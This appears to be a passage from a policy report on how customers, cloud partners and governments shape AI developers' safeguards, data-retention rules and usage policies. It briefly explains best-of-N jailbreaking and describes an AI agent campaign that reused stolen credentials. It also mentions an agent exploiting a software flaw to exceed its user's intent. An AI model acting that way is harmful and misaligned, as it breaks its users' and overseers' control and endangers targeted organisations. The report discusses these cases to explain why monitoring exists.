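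Even if the Pentagon had spent the entire $200 million in those nine months, it would have supplied only 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue. By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning $200 million in little more than a day. Fried reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules or terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue.

The calculation omits what the Pentagon paid for Claude through Palantir and other contractors. Those payments would have to be very large to change the result, because direct and indirect purchases together would need to reach about $660 million to equal 2% of nine-month revenue, the share the ministry supplied in the earlier worked example. The Pentagon was therefore probably a far less important customer to Anthropic in 2026 than the ministry was to its developer. If the Pentagon had leverage that year, most of it must have come from its ability to harm Anthropic in ways other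 than withdrawing its own payments.

### Is concentration rising or falling?

Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers is falling. The top two supplied 24% of revenue in 2025 and at most 20% in the first nine months of 2026, since neither exceeded 10%. The decline seems to have continued during 2026. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five supplied 21%. Their share over the full nine months was about 25%, so they must have supplied roughly 29% in the first half. That estimate relies on rounded figures and assumes that the same five companies led throughout.

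The trend could reverse quickly. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. At that rate, a customer whose spending grows much faster than average can soon become one of the largest. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that some customers' shares of revenue may increase, but companies have legal reasons to list every such risk, so the warning is not a forecast.

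Broader measures have not fallen in the same way. Ramp found that the top 1% still accounted for 80% of business revenue even as more businesses began paying for AI. OpenAI's figures are too sparse to show a trend in individual customers' shares. The cloud companies' share of Anthropic's sales has levelled off at nearly half, so Anthropic now depends much more on a few resellers than on any small group of final buyers.

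## What business customers ask developers to loosen or tighten

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so any evidence that large customers want looser rules than a developer has set should be easiest to find among Anthropic's business customers. Businesses have openly asked mostly for lower prices, fewer mistaken refusals and control over their own data, and some have asked for closer monitoring. Requests for uses that a policy bans are much harder to find, perhaps because customers make them in confidence.

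### Pressure on price

The pressure on price is well documented. In June 2026 a consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, also told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for AI developers.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and began charging 75% less for the model to reread material it had already processed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that this would cut the cost of a typical workload by about 25%, and the cost of work done largely by AI agents by up to 45%. These figures imply that rereading had made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of a bill for mostly agent work.

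Anthropic announced the price cut together with changes to data retention and safeguards, and described all three as responses to customer feedback. A customer that began using Fable that month could have been responding to any of the three.

### Why detecting misuse requires stored records

Developers can detect some attacks only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1 in 500 chance, 500 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer can easily see the repetition if it keeps a month of records, but not if it discards each prompt after checking it.

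Attackers can also split a harmful job into parts that look innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen login credentials from one session to the next. A thief who uses a real customer's credentials is hard to catch for the same reason, since each request may look ordinary until someone compares it with the customer's usual behaviour.

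Anthropic used this argument to justify a new rule when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is only for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June the company required every prompt and answer to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models.

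The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to accept storage or use other models. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Anthropic's staff could open a stored conversation only if the company's systems had flagged potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A log that reviewers could not alter recorded each access.

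### Why regulated businesses objected

A law firm's prompts may contain confidential legal advice, a bank's may describe an unannounced merger, and a hospital's may include patient records. Strict rules often govern who may see such material, and even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is an outsider. Customers told Anthropic that their own staff, already trained and cleared for the work, should check warnings. They also objected that letting another company hold their data would require them to notify all their clients and update contracts. These objections concern who holds and reads the data rather than what customers may do with Claude.

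Anthropic says it designed a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. It talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. One industry group said eight of its members had helped define who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated systems could review, and when a person could look. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards because its industry needed them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

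### How Anthropic changed the retention rule

Reuters reported on 20 August that Anthropic planned to change its data retention rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers hold the records themselves. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could use it by 23 November.

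Popular AI (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that the new system still requires a copy of the records but moves it elsewhere. Anthropic's automated monitoring can still compare the records over time. The main thing Anthropic gave up was review by its own staff.

Anthropic made a larger concession on 1 September, when it began letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the offer to Fable 5.2, which followed on 9 November. The offer covers only a customer's own internal business applications, unless Anthropic has agreed terms with the maker of a product built on Claude, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Customers without this arrangement or the new system remain under the 30-day rule.

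| | June rule | Temporary arrangement from September | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and answers | Anthropic or the cloud company | No one | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| What automated monitoring can examine | Patterns across 30 days | Each request as it arrives | Patterns across a rolling period |
| Who reviews a warning about stored conversations | Staff of Anthropic or the cloud company | No one, since there are no stored conversations | The customer's staff |

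The temporary arrangement is the clearest example of business customers obtaining a weaker safeguard. It relied on request-by-request checks, which Anthropic called insufficient in the same announcement that offered the arrangement. For about twelve weeks, eligible customers had no option that combined private storage with monitoring across requests. A reputable bank is unlikely to launch a cyberattack with Claude, but a thief with the bank's credentials might, and Anthropic had cited stolen credentials as one reason for keeping records.

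Customers may have won this change through leverage, since they asked for it and had alternatives. Willing attributes the change to pushback from businesses and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. Customers could also turn to open-weight models. Sacra reports that Fireworks, a US company that runs other developers' models, offered the Chinese model Kimi K3 with zero data retention.

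Persuasion may explain part of the change. Customers told Anthropic about legal and contractual obstacles, and engineers found a design that preserved most of the monitoring. The customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement praise the result, and none mentions a threat to leave, but Anthropic chose whom to quote.

There is little evidence of how much revenue the June rule cost Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company discusses Fable's retention problems in its prospectus. Mowshowitz lists them among several possible reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, alongside unpopular Opus models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and a seasonal dip, but does not estimate how much revenue each one cost. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. The retention rule applied without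 the September exemption for two months of the third quarter, so it could have contributed to the slowdown, but the timing fits the other explanations equally well.

Many businesses wanted the same change because they faced similar confidentiality rules. None of these customers supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, so whatever leverage they had probably didn't come mainly from any one customer's share. But together they could withhold far more money than any one of them could alone. A developer can therefore face strong pressure to alter a safeguard even when its revenue is spread across many customers.

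### Mistaken refusals and vetted access

Customers also complain about safeguards that flag harmless requests. When Fable's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, the request usually goes to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. A security engineer who chooses Fable to check an employer's own software may therefore get an answer from a weaker model.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that its latest biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than those it launched with Fable 5. It also said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

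The biology figure reflects better accuracy, because it counts only harmless requests. The cybersecurity figure also reflects a change in what Anthropic allows. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them. Some of the 60% reduction therefore came from permitting work that the earlier safeguards restricted, and Anthropic's figure does not separate this from the gain in accuracy.

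Defenders and attackers both start by finding a vulnerability. Anthropic relaxed this restriction even though the underlying model had stronger cyber capabilities than any it had previously released. Outside testers tried to get around the safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That result is useful evidence about the uses that remain forbidden, but it doesn't measure how much the newly permitted searches would help an attacker.

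Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1 still redirect requests for penetration testing (in which security workers attack a system to find its weaknesses), exploit generation, and research and development in the life sciences.

Specialists who need those abilities must go through Anthropic's vetted-access programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives access to Mythos 5.1 and had enrolled its first participants by September. The Cyber Verification Program offered access to some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards for defensive work, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models. At that point, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

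Vetted access lets a developer meet a hospital researcher's needs without loosening safeguards for everyone. In principle, it also makes spending less important, since applicants qualify based on their work. It is unclear whether large customers still get access more easily, and testing that would require records of who applied, what they spent and how long they waited.

The evidence that customers caused these changes is weaker than in the retention case. Anthropic says it was addressing customer feedback on safeguards, but it does not identify a customer that asked to search for vulnerabilities or describe what Anthropic would have lost by refusing. Better classifiers would have been worth building for small customers too.

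### Requests for stricter terms

Some customers want more monitoring, provided they control it. Businesses told Anthropic that they had long monitored their own staff for misconduct and now wanted help monitoring AI agents too. Pogorelec explains that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can detect an agent that exceeds its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database. The customer would be the victim, so it has good reason to want strong safeguards.

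Customers also obtained stricter control over access to the monitoring records. They can encrypt the records with their own keys, set access policies and keep audit logs of who views them. The warnings omit prompts and answers, so a security team can share them without spreading that material. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told Pogorelec's outlet that this balance between data control and model safety was critical to wider adoption in security-sensitive organisations.

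Schools have also obtained tighter privacy terms. Anthropic's data agreement for schools keeps student data covered by FERPA, the US student-privacy law, under the school's control. The agreement still requires the school and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

There is much less public evidence about liability and reliability, because companies usually negotiate compensation and service guarantees in confidential contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Because this warning concerns what customers might do, it is little evidence of what they have already obtained. Anthropic also warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which gives the company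 a strong reason to resist open-ended liability.

### What customers who break the rules pay

Some customers ignore the rules without asking for an exception. Customers that Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion, based on the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Together they paid at least as much as the average customer among Anthropic's five largest.

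The estimate combines breaches of the usage policy, which might include attempted cyberattacks, with breaches of the commercial terms, which might do no direct harm to anyone outside the company. Without a breakdown, readers cannot tell how much of the money came from dangerous uses. The estimate also counts revenue by customer, so it may include what a rule-breaking company paid for permitted work.

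Anthropic earned this revenue from customers before it restricted or closed their accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September and expects these customers' share of revenue to fall. It warned investors that enforcement could slow growth but did not predict by how much. Some customers may return through replacement accounts, and better monitoring may reveal violations that Anthropic has missed.

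Enforcement probably costs Anthropic well below $2 billion. If Anthropic kept half of each dollar after the cost of serving these customers, like the developer in the earlier example, it would lose about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion in margin. Reusing the freed computing capacity would reduce this loss.

Even so, the estimate points to an incentive to monitor poorly. A developer that does so finds fewer violators, keeps their payments for longer and can report a lower percentage. Another developer's low figure might therefore mean that its customers behave better or that it monitors them less carefully. Zero data retention makes developers even harder to compare, because it removes records that could expose violations.

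None of this shows that large customers bargained for lenient enforcement. Anthropic has not identified the violators, and their leverage would depend heavily on how many there were. Each of thousands of small accounts would have almost none, but if a handful of companies supplied most of the $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, closing any one of their accounts would mean losing a lot of revenue. Anthropic stepped up enforcement in a quarter when its growth was slowing, which suggests that the risk of losing sales did not stop it from acting against paying customers.

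## Cloud companies as resellers, suppliers and investors

Cloud companies bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue through resale. They also have influence over developers because they supply computing power, own shares in developers and sell rival models. Anthropic calls its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" in its prospectus, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. All three also use Anthropic's models. Anthropic warns that they could put their own need for computing power first and use what they learn about its business to compete with it.

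### Why refusing a cloud partner can cost more

A cloud partner that stopped selling a developer's models could also withhold the machines they run on, so the developer would have no freed capacity to sell to other buyers. In the earlier test for leverage, R (the margin from reselling capacity) would then fall towards zero. H (the further harm) would rise, because the developer might have to turn away customers uninvolved in the dispute.

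Carrying out such a threat would be expensive for the partner too. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its notes and shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September. If a dispute reduced that value by 1%, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion on paper. It would also lose its cut of Claude sales. Cloud companies sold about $16 billion of Claude in the first nine months of 2026, and if they kept the same 16% as in 2025, they earned about $2.6 billion. A partner has a lot of leverage if judged only by the harm it could do, but these losses may make p, the chance that it would act, small.

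### What Anthropic pays its suppliers

Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud companies require it to make minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts from the amended prospectus of 2 November. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the SpaceXAI terms.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
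|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

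The three minimums total $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also expects to pay several providers, including Google, $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for more capacity using Google's chips.

These contracts weaken Anthropic's bargaining position by making it expensive to leave a supplier. If Google demanded a looser usage policy, Anthropic could move its work elsewhere but would still owe Google the minimum payment. The contracts probably also give Anthropic some protection, since a supplier that withheld promised capacity to win a policy dispute would risk a breach that releases Anthropic from paying.

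SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, has more freedom because it can also cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At about $37 billion a year, that is more than the three cloud minimums' combined average of $34 billion. SpaceX also develops the rival Grok models, so it could use the machines itself.

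Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier with that supplier's total revenue, which suggests how much each one needs Anthropic. The commitment equals 63% of revenue for SpaceX, but only 4.1% for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic quickly, but it would put far more of its own income at risk than the others would, unless other buyers wanted the capacity. Amazon could more easily do without Anthropic's payments, though its shareholding in Anthropic gives it another reason to avoid a fight.

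Anthropic has tried to reduce its suppliers' leverage over it. It has spent years building software that moves work between different companies' chips and clouds. It is also starting to lease computing capacity in data centres that other partners will build and manage for it, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Both should make a threat from any single supplier less damaging, although Anthropic will need the cloud companies for years.

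### What the suppliers put into Anthropic

Cloud companies also invest in AI developers. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. Google has promised up to $20 billion of further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion. The shares carry no votes, and the agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%. Each company can waive its own cap.

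The conditions on the promised money matter more for usage policy. Amazon's financing becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Google's depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google may defer some of it if Anthropic misses a target. Zinner reports that Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past.

A revenue target could put indirect pressure on a developer's rules. If a ban reduced Anthropic's sales enough that it missed the target, Anthropic could also lose access to financing, even if Google never mentioned the ban. That pressure is weak while Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, and would be stronger in a downturn.

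None of the reported conditions concerns what customers may do with Claude. However, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed large parts of the commercial agreements before publishing them. The missing details include chip prices, Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity units. US rules let a company omit such details only if it considers them both immaterial and private or confidential, so a hidden clause giving a partner control over usage policy is possible but unlikely.

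Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon may recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Ordinary customers rarely have a comparable claim against a developer.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft is a minor customer of OpenAI but a major supplier, so anyone who looked only at OpenAI's customers would badly underestimate Microsoft's leverage. OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which journalists obtained and OpenAI has not filed publicly, show costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that nearly half of that went to Microsoft. Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million that year, or about 2% of OpenAI's revenue.

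The payments have since grown. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue, and that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. In the following quarter, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

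Microsoft also now depends heavily on one customer. Its filings suggest that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of its AI revenue (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). OpenAI has also promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud (AIStockWire, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*). Either company could therefore seriously harm the other by ending the relationship, so threatening to do so over a usage policy is risky for both.

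### The rights partners have held

The best general account of what cloud companies get for the money they put into AI developers is a January 2025 report by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. A year earlier, the agency had ordered the companies in three partnerships to provide confidential information: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic.

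The FTC's summary lists large shareholdings, rights to a share of revenue, and commitments by the developers to spend billions of dollars on their partners' clouds. Cloud partners also received technical and business information, which one partner described as a "multi-year crystal ball" into AI's future infrastructure needs. This information could include the models themselves, the methods used to develop them, and figures on customers' usage and spending.

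The partnerships also gave cloud companies consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees", according to the report, as quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). A consultation right could affect usage policies by letting a partner object to a decision before the developer announces it. An exclusivity right can restrict which other clouds the developer buys from or sells through, leaving it fewer alternatives if the partner objects to a rule. The FTC staff also found that moving between specialised chips could take a long time, which would strengthen the partner's position even without an exclusive contract.

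The FTC staff studied competition, so their findings provide little evidence about safety rules. Their summary describes the three partnerships together and does not identify a right to approve or veto a developer's usage policy. Many of the terms have since changed, most visibly those between Microsoft and OpenAI.

Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. In January 2025 it gave up that position for new capacity, but kept the right to match other suppliers' offers. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, the two companies rewrote their agreement. Microsoft's announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), set out the main terms:

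- Microsoft held about 27% of the new company.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.
- Azure remained the only cloud through which developers could buy direct access to OpenAI's models, until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could, however, supply US national security customers on any cloud.
- OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel's decision.
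- Microsoft gave up its right to match other suppliers' offers of computing power.

The companies have since revised the agreement again. According to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products by July 2026.

Ending exclusivity gives OpenAI more ways to reach customers if it falls out with Microsoft. But even a non-exclusive right to use the models matters to usage policy, because a partner with that right may be able to serve customers the developer would refuse, without needing the developer to change its rules.

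### Whose usage policy applies

The rules a cloud customer must follow depend on who sells the model and under whose terms. The police force from the earlier example might want to track protest organisers, which the developer's usage policy forbids but the cloud company's does not.

| Arrangement | Example | Whose policy binds the police force | Who can monitor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company offers the model, but the developer runs it | Claude on Microsoft's Foundry | The developer's, along with the cloud company's general terms | The developer |
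| The cloud company runs the model and passes on the developer's terms | Claude on Amazon's Bedrock | Both | The cloud company |
| The cloud company runs and sells the model under its own terms | OpenAI's models on Azure | The cloud company's | The cloud company |

In the first two arrangements, the stricter rule formally applies, so the police force is not allowed to track the organisers. In the second, however, the developer relies on the cloud company to notice a breach, and the cloud company earns money from the customer that committed it. In the third, the developer's ban doesn't apply.

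A cloud company can promote a developer's models for uses that the developer's own policy bans. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned military use. Sam Biddle (2024) reported in *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* that a Microsoft presentation to the Pentagon in October 2023 had suggested using OpenAI's image generator to help train battle management systems. Microsoft described this as an example of a possible use. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation.

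Citing unnamed sources, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Had Banned Military Use. The Pentagon Tested Its Models Through Microsoft Anyway* (2026) that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models while OpenAI's ban on military use was still in force. Microsoft said its own terms governed the service. If so, the Pentagon broke no rule that applied to it, but anyone who had read only OpenAI's usage policy would have believed that the armed forces could not use OpenAI's models.

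Government clouds make such differences harder to detect because they are separate from the commercial service, and classified ones are closed to anyone without clearance. The developer may be unable to see the traffic, as in Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. A developer's rule is then effective only if the contract includes it and the operator is willing to enforce it against a government that may be one of its largest customers.

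The 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI allowed OpenAI to supply national security customers on any cloud, so it could negotiate its own restrictions with them instead of leaving the terms to Microsoft. But direct contracts also put OpenAI under more pressure to relax those restrictions, because it receives demands that would previously have gone to Microsoft.

### The GPT-4 test in India

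In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the test. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board to examine new models for serious risks before release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case public in an interview with Kevin Roose (2024) for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* in the New York Times. Kokotajlo described a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine that some OpenAI employees believed used the unreleased GPT-4. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

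Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Microsoft said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

*The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Keach Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review. An employee stopped one of the independent directors on the way out of a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Neither Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, its president, had raised it during the meeting.

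Microsoft has admitted that it skipped a safety review, but why it did so is unclear. It might have ignored the board deliberately, or its Bing team might have thought a small test did not need approval. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened OpenAI or asked it to weaken the review. The board later gave its approval, perhaps because it found the test safe or because it was reluctant to overrule a partner that was already using the model.

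The case is therefore poor evidence that a cloud partner used leverage to loosen a rule. It is much better evidence that a partner with its own copy of a model can fail to follow a rule the developer relies on, and that the people overseeing the developer may hear about it late.

### Whether a partner has loosened a published rule

No public record shows a cloud partner making a developer loosen its published usage policy. The closest case is OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use, which followed Microsoft's efforts to sell OpenAI's models to the Pentagon. Microsoft would have benefited from the change, but did not need it if Microsoft's own terms already applied to those sales.

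The lack of a record is only moderate evidence that such pressure never occurs. Partners can object privately, and a developer may drop a proposed rule before anyone outside hears of it. A partner that shares a developer's revenue also has a motive to object, because it gains when looser rules increase sales.

There is clearer evidence of a developer imposing a stricter rule on its partners. Amazon accepted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 for customers on Bedrock, even though it was supplying Anthropic with computing power and financing. But Amazon kept control of the records, which may have made the rule easier to accept.

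Cloud companies also add their own restrictions. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to get approval before turning off content filters. In May 2024 it changed its terms to ban US police departments from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition, as TechCrunch reported in *Microsoft bans US police departments from using enterprise AI tool for facial recognition* (2024). In 2025 Microsoft enforced its rules against a government customer by withdrawing some services from an Israeli military unit. Cloud companies sell to thousands of organisations, and a scandal involving one AI customer could damage their reputation and their much larger cloud business.

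A partner's extra rules are most effective when customers cannot get the same model elsewhere. While Azure was the only cloud selling direct access to OpenAI's models, a police department that Microsoft turned away would have had to go to OpenAI itself. But by June 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were selling leading developers' models on their clouds, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Selling through several clouds makes developers less dependent on any one partner, but customers can also more easily look for the cloud company with the loosest rules.

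## Which published rules have changed, and whether customers caused it

Since January 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all relaxed rules on military or intelligence work. Anthropic has also withdrawn a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The US government benefited from most of these changes and may have caused some of them, but a customer can also benefit from a decision that a developer made for other reasons.

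### What would show that a customer caused a change

Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that a customer caused a revision:

1. Timing: the developer revised the rule around the time it was negotiating with the customer or selling to it.
2. A request: a document or witness shows that the customer asked for the change.
3. The stated reason: the developer's own explanation points to the customer.
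4. Comparison: developers that neither had nor wanted that customer left their rules alone.

The timing of a revision is especially weak evidence that a customer caused it, because US agencies were testing or buying AI throughout this period and almost any revision would fall close to some government deal. A developer's admission that it relaxed a safety rule to suit a buyer is good evidence, because companies gain little by admitting this. An explanation that doesn't mention customers is only weak evidence that none was involved.

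Anthropic's September 2026 change to its data retention rule is better documented than any of the revisions below. Customers had asked for the change, and Anthropic attributed it to their objections.

Other causes would leave different evidence. If a developer only wanted clearer drafting, the new text should permit roughly what the old text did. If its leaders changed their minds about national security, they should be willing to supply the armed forces even for little profit. If its models became more capable, some rules should get stricter while others loosen, because new abilities create new dangers as well as new uses.

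Competition is harder to separate from customer influence, because a rival's model threatens a developer only if customers might switch to it. As with the retention rule, many customers together can create that pressure, even if the developer doesn't depend on any single one of them.

It also matters whether the customer was already buying. A developer that earns nothing from the armed forces may still relax a rule to win their business. That motive is commercial, but it does not come from revenue concentration. In the earlier test for leverage, M would then be the margin the developer expects from a future contract.

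### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others. It gave developing or using weapons as an example but left out "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

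The new wording permits more. An army that used ChatGPT to process purchase orders would have broken the old ban, at least as written, but would not break the new one. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the narrower ban could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the company did not directly help develop weapons.

OpenAI first said that it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer and more readable. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) gives this some support. It describes a general reorganisation in which OpenAI sorted its prohibitions into three lists and added rules for people who build their own versions of ChatGPT. But clearer drafting is a poor explanation for removing the ban on "military and warfare", because that ban was easier to apply than the general ban on harm that remained.

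OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, then gave a second explanation, saying the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". OpenAI itself thus linked the revision to a particular government customer.

No public record shows that DARPA asked OpenAI to drop the ban, or that OpenAI would have lost existing business by keeping it. The Pentagon was also a cautious buyer. Its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said in November 2023 that most available systems were not yet mature enough to comply with its ethical principles. The Pentagon could already test OpenAI's models under Microsoft's terms. OpenAI seems to have removed an obstacle to work it wanted, and there is little sign that it gave in to a customer it depended on.

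### Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies

In 2024, Anthropic allowed certain agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but still banned them from using it for disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

Anthropic announced that it was adapting its agreements to governments' needs, missions and legal powers. In the same announcement, it offered two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, through an Amazon marketplace for US intelligence agencies. These agencies would have limited use for models they were not allowed to use for intelligence analysis, so Anthropic could hardly have served them without an exception.

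Anthropic took on more government work in November 2024, when it announced a partnership with Palantir and AWS to supply Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on a system that handles data classified up to "secret", according to *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic’s law enforcement AI limits*.

The permitted uses also seem to have grown. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, a permission Anthropic did not mention in 2024. The comparison is inexact, because the first exceptions may have covered different agencies, and Anthropic may not regard a lawful military operation as malicious.

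Outsiders learned of that permission only because the two sides went to court. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes in its *Anthropic Usage Policy* that Anthropic has no mechanism for telling the public which exceptions it has granted.

Anthropic's leaders may have wanted this work for its own sake. In February 2026 its chief executive wrote that the company had acted "proactively" to supply the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, out of a belief in using AI to defend democracies (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The company had been the first developer to build custom models for national security customers. Amodei published the statement during the dispute with the Pentagon, when stressing support for national defence helped the company. But Anthropic had also given national security reasons in 2024, before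 the dispute.

The exceptions are the clearest case of customers' needs shaping a developer's rules, because Anthropic wrote them for particular customers and said so. They are much weaker evidence that those customers had leverage over Anthropic. Refusing would have meant giving up a new market, but nothing public suggests that an agency threatened Anthropic or that the company already relied on agencies for much of its revenue.

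### Meta's exception for US defence

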